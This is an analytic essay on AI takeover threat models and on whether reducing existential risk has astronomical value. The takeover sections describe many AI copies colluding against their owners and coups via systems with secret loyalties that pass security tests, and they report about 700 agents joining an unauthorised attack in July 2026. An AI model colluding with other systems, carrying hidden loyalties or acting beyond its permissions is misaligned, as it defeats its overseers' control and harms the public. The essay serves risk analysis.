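If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 89 days, as METR estimates, a system four months ahead could complete tasks about 2.6 times as long as its rivals can. Its owner might win most of the customers, but the system would be far too weak to defeat the rest of the world.

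The true gap could be wider, because outsiders mostly compare models that companies have released. OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra and kept the model to itself. Suppose a leading company's best internal model is six months ahead of the one it sells, while its closest rival holds models back for only a month. If the released models are four months apart, the internal ones are nine months apart. If capability doubled every four months, the leader would be almost five times as capable as its rival instead of twice as capable. If it doubled every month for at least nine months, the leader would be about 500 times as capable instead of 16 times.

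Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in a takeoff. If they do, public comparisons will become less reliable just when the size of the lead matters most. Even if a follower has an equally good model, it may have far fewer chips and so run far fewer copies of it.

Close competition makes a takeover by one system less likely but increases the chance that somebody deploys a dangerous one. Bostrom (2017), in a paper on openness in AI development, argued that sharing algorithms and code would make the race closer and make it less likely that a small group would gain control of the future. But a developer in a close race can't easily stop to make its system safe. If it has a four-month lead and the necessary safety work takes six months, it will be two months behind when it finishes. It faces a similar problem if a safety measure makes its AI slower.

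Openness could even help a very small team to win if the necessary hardware were already available and superintelligence required only one more insight, because almost anyone with access to the shared research could have that insight. Thorstad accepts that a single software insight could in principle produce superintelligence, but says Bostrom gives no evidence that this is likely.

### Many AI systems acting together

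Competition between developers wouldn't protect people if their AI systems cooperated with one another. Bales and colleagues call this possibility "supernumerosity" and cite a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. In this argument, enough copies working together might seize power through sheer numbers, even if none was ahead of the others or cleverer than a talented human.

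The number of copies matters less than how much work they can do. As Eth and Davidson warned, millions of copies might do the work of only a few thousand people if each one thought slowly. A few thousand hostile experts would be comparable to a large criminal organization, and a hundred million to the workforce of a large country. Karnofsky's argument requires something closer to the second figure, which depends on chip supply and software efficiency, but it doesn't require intelligence to keep accelerating.

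Grace argues that an enormous number of copies of an AI could together be more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because different people would own them and use them for different purposes. She says this usually happens when a new technology spreads. For example, a company might sell versions of its AI to many organizations, each of which adapts it to its own goals.

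Much therefore depends on whether the copies would cooperate against their owners. A conspiracy of independent agents is hard to keep secret. If each of 700 AI systems had an independent 1 percent chance of alerting a human, the chance that all of them would stay silent is less than one in a thousand. But copies of one model aren't independent, since whatever leads one to stay silent may lead the others to as well. Bostrom points out that AI systems built from the same template might all have the same flaw, and that openness could spread that template to many developers.

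In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which showed that AI agents can cooperate on a large scale without permission. This is worrying evidence about copies made by one company and working on the same test, but much weaker evidence about systems from rival companies, which might have different goals and different owners watching them.

Some people hope that AI systems would keep each other in check. In a 2007 talk that a commenter quoted in the discussion of Grace's guide, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro suggested that people and AI systems could live under a kind of constitution. People might be too slow to monitor advanced AI, but other AI systems could do it and would have an interest in stopping any that broke the rules.

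Bostrom doubts that such a balance would protect people for long. Early modern humans competed with one another, but this did little to protect the other human species alive at the time. AI systems might also ally with one another. Without a state strong enough to enforce the law, people could end up like small principalities in seventeenth-century Europe, seeking the protection of whichever large power seemed likely to win. This is a good reply to the idea that competition guarantees safety, but it doesn't show that AI systems would unite against people. An alliance between some people and some AI systems would be just as possible.

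People could make a takeover easier by giving AI systems power beforehand. An AI that already commands an army's drones, for example, doesn't have to break into a military network. In such a takeover, the systems would use the power they had been given to seize the rest, whereas in gradual disempowerment people lose influence without any takeover.

Which AI systems could take over in this case depends on which ones people have bought. If several companies supply the AI that runs armies, power grids and banks, their systems would have to cooperate to take over. If most countries rely on copies of one model, and the copies pursue the same goal, the result would be very close to a takeover by a single system. The model could become that widespread over decades of ordinary growth because customers chose it.

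### A few people using AI to take over

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize power, including in an established democracy.

The main obstacle to a coup has always been that its leaders need soldiers to follow their orders and officials to carry out their policies, and any of these people can refuse or warn others. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways AI could remove this obstacle.

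1. A head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
2. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems. Military robots might pass every security test, for example, and then carry out a coup after the army had deployed them.
3. A few people in a company or government could keep the best AI for themselves and use its superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power.

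The first two routes require AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials, and people willing to put it in those positions, but not a singularity or even a lead over other AI developers. On the normal-technology view, armed forces and governments might take decades to automate that much of their work, which would delay a coup but not rule it out.

Rapid growth would help the third route, a coup by one group, the most, because a few months of exclusive access would give the group a much larger advantage than it would during slower growth. But the group mainly needs a lead over its own government and fellow citizens, and a foreign competitor only four months behind might do nothing to help them. Epoch's figures on close competition are therefore weaker evidence against a coup than against a single AI system conquering the world.

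The argument also doesn't have to answer the difficult question of why AI would want power, because some people already want it and the AI only has to obey them. Research that makes AI more obedient could therefore reduce the risk of a takeover by AI while making a coup easier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most powerful models with several independent groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that secret loyalties in one company's AI couldn't affect every system.

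These safeguards are easier to put in place before armed forces and ministries depend on AI, and they would be useful at any speed of AI progress. They could still fail if the people responsible for enforcing them were planning the coup. A successful group would at first control only one country. To rule the world, it would have to overpower or outlast the others, and its chances would depend on how far ahead its AI was and how long the lead lasted.

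## Whether the far future hangs on a short dangerous period

If an AI system or a small group took over permanently, everyone born afterward would live with the result. Many people who work on AI risk therefore think the coming decades matter more than any other period. Humanity could last for billions of years, so even a small reduction in the chance of losing that future might do more good than almost any other use of the same money. Thorstad calls this the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available efforts to reduce existential risk have astronomically high expected value.

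In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that high risk usually weakens the thesis, although most people would expect the opposite. He addresses people who put the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at around 20 percent, such as Ord, who estimates one in six by 2100.

### Why high risk doesn't make prevention more valuable

Thorstad starts with a simple model from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity has a 1 − *r* chance of surviving the first century, a (1 − *r*)² chance of surviving the first two, and so on. The expected value of the world is therefore

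*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk stays at 20 percent per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with nearly a thousand if the risk stays at 0.1 percent.

Suppose people cut this century's risk *r* by a fraction *f*, without changing later risks. If *f* is 0.1, a risk of 20 percent falls to 18 percent. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival brings a value of *v* for this century and *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the rest of the future, which add up to *v*/*r*. The benefit is *fr* × *v*/*r*, which equals *fv*.

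The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it from 20 to 10 percent is worth as much as halving it from 2 to 1 percent. A higher risk gives people more to prevent, but it also makes humanity more likely to die out in a later century, and the two effects cancel out. Removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life. Cutting it by a trillionth of its level would be worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

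He tries several changes to the model. If people cut risk by one percentage point instead of by a fraction, the benefit is 0.5*v* when the risk is 2 percent and only 0.05*v* when it is 20 percent. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10 percent cut in risk is worth 50*v* at a risk of 0.2 percent but 0.5*v* at 20 percent. If value grows with the square of that number, these figures become almost 50,000*v* and 4.5*v*. Growth therefore makes prevention more valuable, but far more so for optimists about risk than for pessimists. Even a 10 percent cut in the risk of every future century is worth only five ninths of a century's value if the risk starts at 20 percent.

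### How a short dangerous period changes the result

Thorstad thinks pessimists about risk have one promising way to defend the thesis. They can say that humanity is in a "time of perils", an idea he traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this hypothesis, new technology has made the present dangerous, but risk will fall and stay low if humanity survives the next few centuries.

Let the danger last for *N* centuries, counting this one, with a risk of *r* in each. Afterward the risk is lower, and the future is worth V_SAFE, which is *v*(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ if the later risk is *r*ₗ per century. Cutting this century's risk still raises the chance of surviving it by *fr*. The survivors then have a (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) chance of getting through the remaining dangerous centuries. Adding what they gain along the way to what they gain if they reach safety gives a total benefit of

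*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) *f* V_SAFE.

The first part is never more than *fv*, so a very large benefit must come from the second. The table shows the benefit of a 10 percent cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20 percent per century. Thorstad gives the figures for two centuries and longer. The first column applies his formula to a single century.

| Later risk per century | *N* = 1 | *N* = 2 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 | *N* = 50 |
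|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2.0*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1 percent | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01 percent | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

(One sentence in the paper gives 160 centuries for *N* = 2 and a later risk of 0.1 percent, but Thorstad's formula and table both give 16.)

Reducing catastrophic risk now has a large benefit only if the danger is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 percent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64 percent chance of surviving the weekend, so they should spend heavily on safety. The second has less than one chance in 10³⁵ of surviving the year, so they would do better to enjoy the time left.

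### Three jobs for a singularity

A singularity could matter to this argument in three ways. It could create the danger by producing AI that people can't control. It could make the danger brief, because an intelligence explosion would leave humanity either safe or lost within days or months. And it could end the danger, because a superintelligence with good goals might prevent wars, stop engineered pandemics and keep anyone else from building AI with bad goals. Bostrom's singleton, however it arose, would be well placed to do the same.

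*High risk, low reward* doesn't answer the argument that AI would end the danger, though this argument matters most to many people who worry about AI. In a footnote, Thorstad says that a response depends on conceptual and empirical questions about AI that are difficult to address in one paper. His growth-rate objection is a partial answer, but only if ending the danger requires a singularity.

The first job doesn't. If the power-seeking argument succeeds, AI can be dangerous without explosive growth.

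Slower AI could probably also make the dangerous period short enough, because the model measures time in centuries. If AI became dangerous in 2040 and people had it securely under control by 2120, the danger would have lasted eighty years, which is far longer than an intelligence explosion but very short in Thorstad's table. If the later risk is 0.1 percent, a second dangerous century reduces the benefit by only a fifth. The greater worry is that slow change, such as gradual disempowerment, might never bring the danger to a clear end.

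The third job is much harder without a singularity. Cutting risk from 20 percent to 1 percent per century would be an extraordinary achievement, but a 10 percent cut in today's risk would then be worth no more than 2*v*. For that cut to be worth 20*v*, the later risk would have to be two hundred times lower than today's. In an intelligence explosion, the first superintelligence might have no rival of equal ability. AI of roughly human ability could help by inspecting orders for synthetic DNA or finding flaws in software, but attackers might have AI that was just as good.

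Risk also has to stay low after it falls. In an online discussion of his argument, Thorstad distinguished a permanent fall in risk from a fall followed by occasional spikes. He thinks it is harder to defend the claim that risk will fall permanently without superintelligent AI, because people will keep inventing destructive technologies and some future leaders will be reckless.

Cutting today's risk is worth much less if danger returns later. For example, humanity might pass through two dangerous centuries and then repeat a cycle of nine centuries with a risk of 0.01 percent each and one with a risk of 20 percent. The future after the first two centuries would then be worth about 49*v*, instead of the 9,999*v* expected if the risk stayed at 0.01 percent. A 10 percent cut in today's risk would be worth about 0.8*v* instead of 160*v*, even though nine tenths of later centuries would be equally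 safe in both cases.

### Wisdom, space and wealth

Thorstad examines three ways the danger might end without AI. One is that humanity becomes wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. Ord compares humanity to a young person who could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that even complete unity would have a limited effect. If the people of a country with 5 percent of the world's population started to care about everyone alive instead of only each other, they would care about twenty times as many people. For India or China, which each have over 15 percent, the increase would be less than sevenfold. He thinks unity could not reduce risk nearly as much as necessary.

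Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000 per century, a tiny part of his total of one in six. Thorstad doubts that an AI able to control all life on Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Colonies many light years apart might be safer, but building them would take millennia, which is too long for a short dangerous period.

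He takes the economic argument more seriously. In a model published in 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner assumes that consumption increases risk and safety goods reduce it:

risk = δ × *C*^ε × *H*^(−β)

Here *C* is consumption, *H* is the amount of safety goods, and δ, ε and β are constants. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they devote more of their work to safety. For example, if ε and β are both 1, and consumption doubles while safety goods quadruple, the risk halves. If the annual risk starts at 0.2 percent and halves every fifty years, humanity has about an 87 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If the risk stayed at 0.2 percent, a catastrophe would almost certainly happen eventually.

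In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that pessimists mainly fear new technology, such as AI and engineered diseases, rather than consumption. Safety technology can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it, so Ord thinks developing such a system would be a bad idea. The model also assumes that society divides its resources in the best way, but each country would prefer others to pay for the world's safety, and politicians care about the next election.

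In a later version, Aschenbrenner and Trammell replace safety goods with the share of output that society gives up to reduce risk, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). This makes the argument less dependent on safety technology, but people still have to choose well and coordinate. *The Economics of p(doom)* also raises a problem specific to AI. If people fix the values of powerful AI before they realize that growth is increasing the risk, the AI may underestimate the danger and do too little about it.

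If the economic argument is right, slow growth could be dangerous. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth may raise the annual risk but reduce the number of risky years before society is rich enough to concentrate on safety. If the dangerous stage lasts 200 years with an annual risk of 0.1 percent, the total risk is about 18 percent. If doubling the growth rate shortens that stage to 100 years but raises the annual risk to 0.15 percent, the total risk is about 14 percent.

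For AI, this reasoning works only if safety comes from wealth. If safety depends on research that takes years no matter how rich people are, faster growth leaves less time to do it. In that case, someone who doubts a singularity can expect a longer dangerous period but a better chance of surviving it.

### Why Shulman expects risk to fall

In a 2022 forum comment, Shulman gave seven reasons to think that existential risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. Wealth and technology could make people immune to natural disasters. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization could stop engineered diseases, and countries not involved in a nuclear war could withstand a nuclear winter. Local production would let economies recover from disruption, and space colonies would survive a disaster in one place. Aligned AI could block misaligned AI. AI police could enforce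 treaties against war with weapons of mass destruction, and could keep doing so for billions of years.

None of the first five reasons requires a singularity, and all of them would still apply if the technology took centuries to develop. If the dangerous period lasted three centuries and the risk then fell to 0.1 percent, cutting today's risk by 10 percent would still be worth about 13*v*. But these five offer little protection against AI itself, and better technology could also help attackers. Someone who mainly fears AI has to rely on the last two reasons, which require AI that people can trust and that nobody can overpower.

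Shulman thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching such a robust state. He gives each reason in a single line, so his comment outlines what a full argument would have to include but doesn't make one.

### A danger that people face once

In Thorstad's model, people face risk again every century. With AI, the danger might instead be much greater during the first critical attempt to get its goals right than at any other time. If that attempt succeeds and the AI helps to prevent later mistakes, that period of high risk is over.

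In the online discussion where this comparison appeared, a commenter showed how uncertainty about timing can make a single danger look permanent. Suppose raising the sail carries a 50 percent risk of falling in, there is no other danger, and nobody knows when the sailor will try it. A simple rule for estimating unknown chances gives a one in three chance of an attempt in the next century, and so about a 17 percent chance that the sailor falls in. A hundred centuries from now, the risk for a single century is still about 0.01 percent. The danger seems never to end, even though the sailor has a 50 percent chance of staying on board forever.

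This is a good objection to treating AI as a constant hazard. Slower growth doesn't refute it, because the transition could take decades. But a transition can also leave a lasting risk, as the invention of nuclear weapons did. AI could do the same if companies keep building new systems that might be misaligned. If one new generation arrived each year and each carried a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, the risk over a century would be almost 10 percent, even if the first generation had been safe.

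An intelligence explosion gives a clearer reason to expect a single transition, because the first superintelligence could stop people from building dangerous successors. With slower growth, governments or many AI systems together would have to do this, and keep doing it.

### Making safety permanent

*AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is about how advanced AI could keep institutions and values stable for a very long time. People change their minds and die, while software can make exact copies of itself and check them for errors. An AI system could therefore keep enforcing a rule long after the people who wrote it are gone.

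*AGI and Lock-In* suggests that a dominant aligned AI would probably withstand challenges from misaligned ones, according to a 2023 study by David Bernard of the research organization Rethink Priorities. Bernard calls this speculative because nobody knows how capable the aligned AI would need to be or how much freedom people would have to give up.

This kind of permanence doesn't logically require explosive growth. Several countries could spend fifty years building AI that monitors a treaty, and then make it very difficult for any of them to withdraw. But permanence would be less secure without a dominant system, because many AI systems of similar strength enforcing different rules might fight one another or make bargains that later broke down. A singularity could produce one clear winner, whereas slower growth would make permanent safety depend much more on politics.

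A singularity would also make the question urgent. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that explosive progress would bring, in quick succession, many new technologies for making arrangements permanent. It puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at over one in three. Someone who thinks the chance is much lower has less reason to expect these technologies soon.

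Locking in permanent arrangements might keep risk low, but it wouldn't guarantee a good future. The AI police in Shulman's list could enforce a dictatorship as reliably as a peace treaty, and a permanent dictatorship might itself be an existential catastrophe.

### A small chance of a very long future

Defenders of the astronomical value thesis don't have to show that the danger will probably be short. Shulman cites the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that when people are unsure which discount rate is right, the lowest plausible rate dominates over long periods. The same applies to risk. If there is an even chance that risk stays at 20 percent per century and an even chance that it falls to 0.01 percent, the average is about 10 percent. A constant 10 percent risk would give humanity only about a 0.5 percent chance of surviving fifty centuries, but the actual chance is almost 50 percent,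 because humanity would almost certainly survive if the risk fell.

In Thorstad's most favourable case, the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01 percent. Cutting this century's risk by 10 percent is then worth 160*v*, compared with 0.1*v* if there is no short dangerous period. If we give the favourable case a small credence *p* and the other case the remaining 1 − *p*, the expected benefit is (160*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))*v*.

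| Credence in the favourable case | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 80*v* |
| 10 percent | 16*v* |
| 0.1 percent | 0.26*v* |
| 0.001 percent | 0.10*v* |

A 10 percent credence in the hypothesis therefore makes prevention about 160 times as valuable as it would be without the hypothesis. At 0.1 percent, prevention is only about two and a half times as valuable, and at 0.001 percent the hypothesis makes almost no difference.

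These figures assume that every century is equally valuable. If people later settled other star systems, a safe century might be worth a million times as much as this one. The favourable case would then be worth about 160 million *v*, and even a one in a million credence in it would contribute 160*v*. Thorstad accepts that, under many assumptions, a credence this small can yield astronomical value.

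Thorstad responds by "shedding zeroes", an approach he also takes in his planned book. If someone thinks the best way to improve the far future is 10¹⁵ times as good as the best way to help people now, a credence of 10⁻⁵ in the time of perils cuts that advantage to 10¹⁰. Doubts about their moral theory, or about whether the future will be good, could each remove another zero. He says uncertainty about the time of perils alone might remove three to ten zeroes.

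This is a reasonable way to combine objections, but only a strong doubt reduces the estimate tenfold. A credence of one half only halves it, and cancelling an advantage of 10¹⁵ would take about fifty independent doubts of that size. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a credence as low as 10⁻⁵ is justified.

The hypothesis is that risk has risen sharply, will soon fall almost to nothing, and will never rise again. That is an unusual path for any quantity, and Thorstad thinks that without a supporting argument, the right credence in it might be below one in a million, or even one in a billion. One reader replied that the sharp rise is the most surprising part, and that pessimists about risk already accept it, since humanity could hardly have survived this long if the risk had always been 20 percent per century. Given the rise, a later fall may be no stranger than permanent danger.

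That reply makes Thorstad's lowest figures hard to defend, but risk could also keep rising, rise and fall repeatedly, or fall a long way and settle at 1 percent. Only a deeper, lasting fall gives the favourable figures. A singularity would be a specific reason to expect such a fall, so people who doubt a singularity should be less confident that risk will fall that far and stay there, unless Shulman's other reasons persuade them.

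People also disagree about whether to act on tiny chances of enormous benefits. Always maximizing expected value could require giving up everything for a one in a trillion chance at a large enough prize. Many people find this fanatical, and some decision theories give small probabilities less weight. The objection is weak when the credence is 10 percent but strong when it is one in a million.

### What Rethink Priorities found

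Bernard's study breaks the argument that AI will end the time of perils into 18 premises. The first few are claims that AI is dangerous now, and they don't assume superintelligence. The next ones are that aligned AI could solve other existential risks, prevent misaligned AI, stay aligned indefinitely and stay out of the hands of bad actors, and that no unknown danger would destroy humanity anyway. The rest concern whether the future would be large and good, and how much future lives matter morally.

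If the argument needed all 18 premises and each had an independent 50 percent chance of being true, it would have a 0.00038 percent chance of succeeding. At 75 percent for each premise, the chance would be 0.56 percent. Bernard warns that these figures are only illustrations, because some premises may be unnecessary and many are probably related. For instance, AI that could prevent every engineered pandemic might also be good at stopping misaligned AI. If the premises formed four independent groups, and each group had a 50 percent chance of being entirely true and was otherwise entirely false, the argument's chance would be about 6 percent, more than ten thousand times the first figure.

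Doubts about a singularity mostly affect the premises about what aligned AI could do. Bernard points out that almost eliminating risk, rather than reducing it, might require "an unreasonably advanced AI". He also describes a future in which AI makes people richer but not necessarily safer, which fits what many people who reject a singularity expect.

Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* combines different patterns of risk with different patterns of growth in value to give 20 scenarios, including a future with several "great filters", or periods of unusually high risk. The time of perils is the special case with only one filter. If humanity had to pass three filters, each with a 20 percent risk, it would have a 51 percent chance of getting through all of them, so surviving the danger from AI wouldn't be enough to secure the future.

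In all 20 scenarios, the value of reducing risk is finite, even over an infinite future. The study concludes from this that a minuscule credence in one scenario won't overshadow all the others, but that doesn't follow, because a finite value can still be large enough to dominate. The study's finding about persistence, or how long an effort keeps risk down, is more useful. Very large benefits generally require long-lasting effects, which may be implausible. A law that makes AI safer for twenty years could be a great success and still fall far short of astronomical value, unless those twenty years included most of the danger.

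### If only people alive now and soon count

Someone who rejects the astronomical value thesis can still want governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley argue for this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, with the kind of cost-benefit analysis the US government uses for road safety. They consider a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

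That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7 percent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans alive today, so the programme would be worth its cost even if only the benefits to them counted.

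The weakest figure is the 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a plausible judgement rather than a measurement. It also covers all three dangers, so it doesn't show that the spending on AI is worthwhile on its own. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By their method, the benefit to living Americans would cover that amount if the spending reduced the chance of such a catastrophe within the decade by about one in 50,000. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe soon could easily accept that a reduction this small is achievable.

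The timing of the catastrophe matters because people discount later benefits and some of those alive today will die before the benefits arrive. If the catastrophe would come in thirty years instead of ten, the $10 billion would have to reduce its probability by at least one in 13,000 to be worth spending. The calculation also counts only deaths, so it omits a gradual loss of human influence in which nobody died, although many living people would care about that loss.

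Thorstad's argument is compatible with all this. He says that the benefits to people alive today may be enough to make some efforts cost-effective, and that his models give little reason to doubt those efforts. Bernard similarly thinks that if only the next few generations count, work on existential risk may be roughly as cost-effective as work on global health or farmed animal welfare. On that view, reducing AI risk is one good cause among several and should be compared with the others on the evidence.

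Some measures would become much harder to justify. Shulman and Thornley give the example of self-sustaining colonies underground or in remote places, whose residents would be permanently cut off from the world and trained to rebuild civilization. Such colonies would do little for most people alive today. Very strict limits on technology could also deprive living people of new medicines. Research on AI safety and outside checks on AI companies cost far less and could protect people who are already alive.
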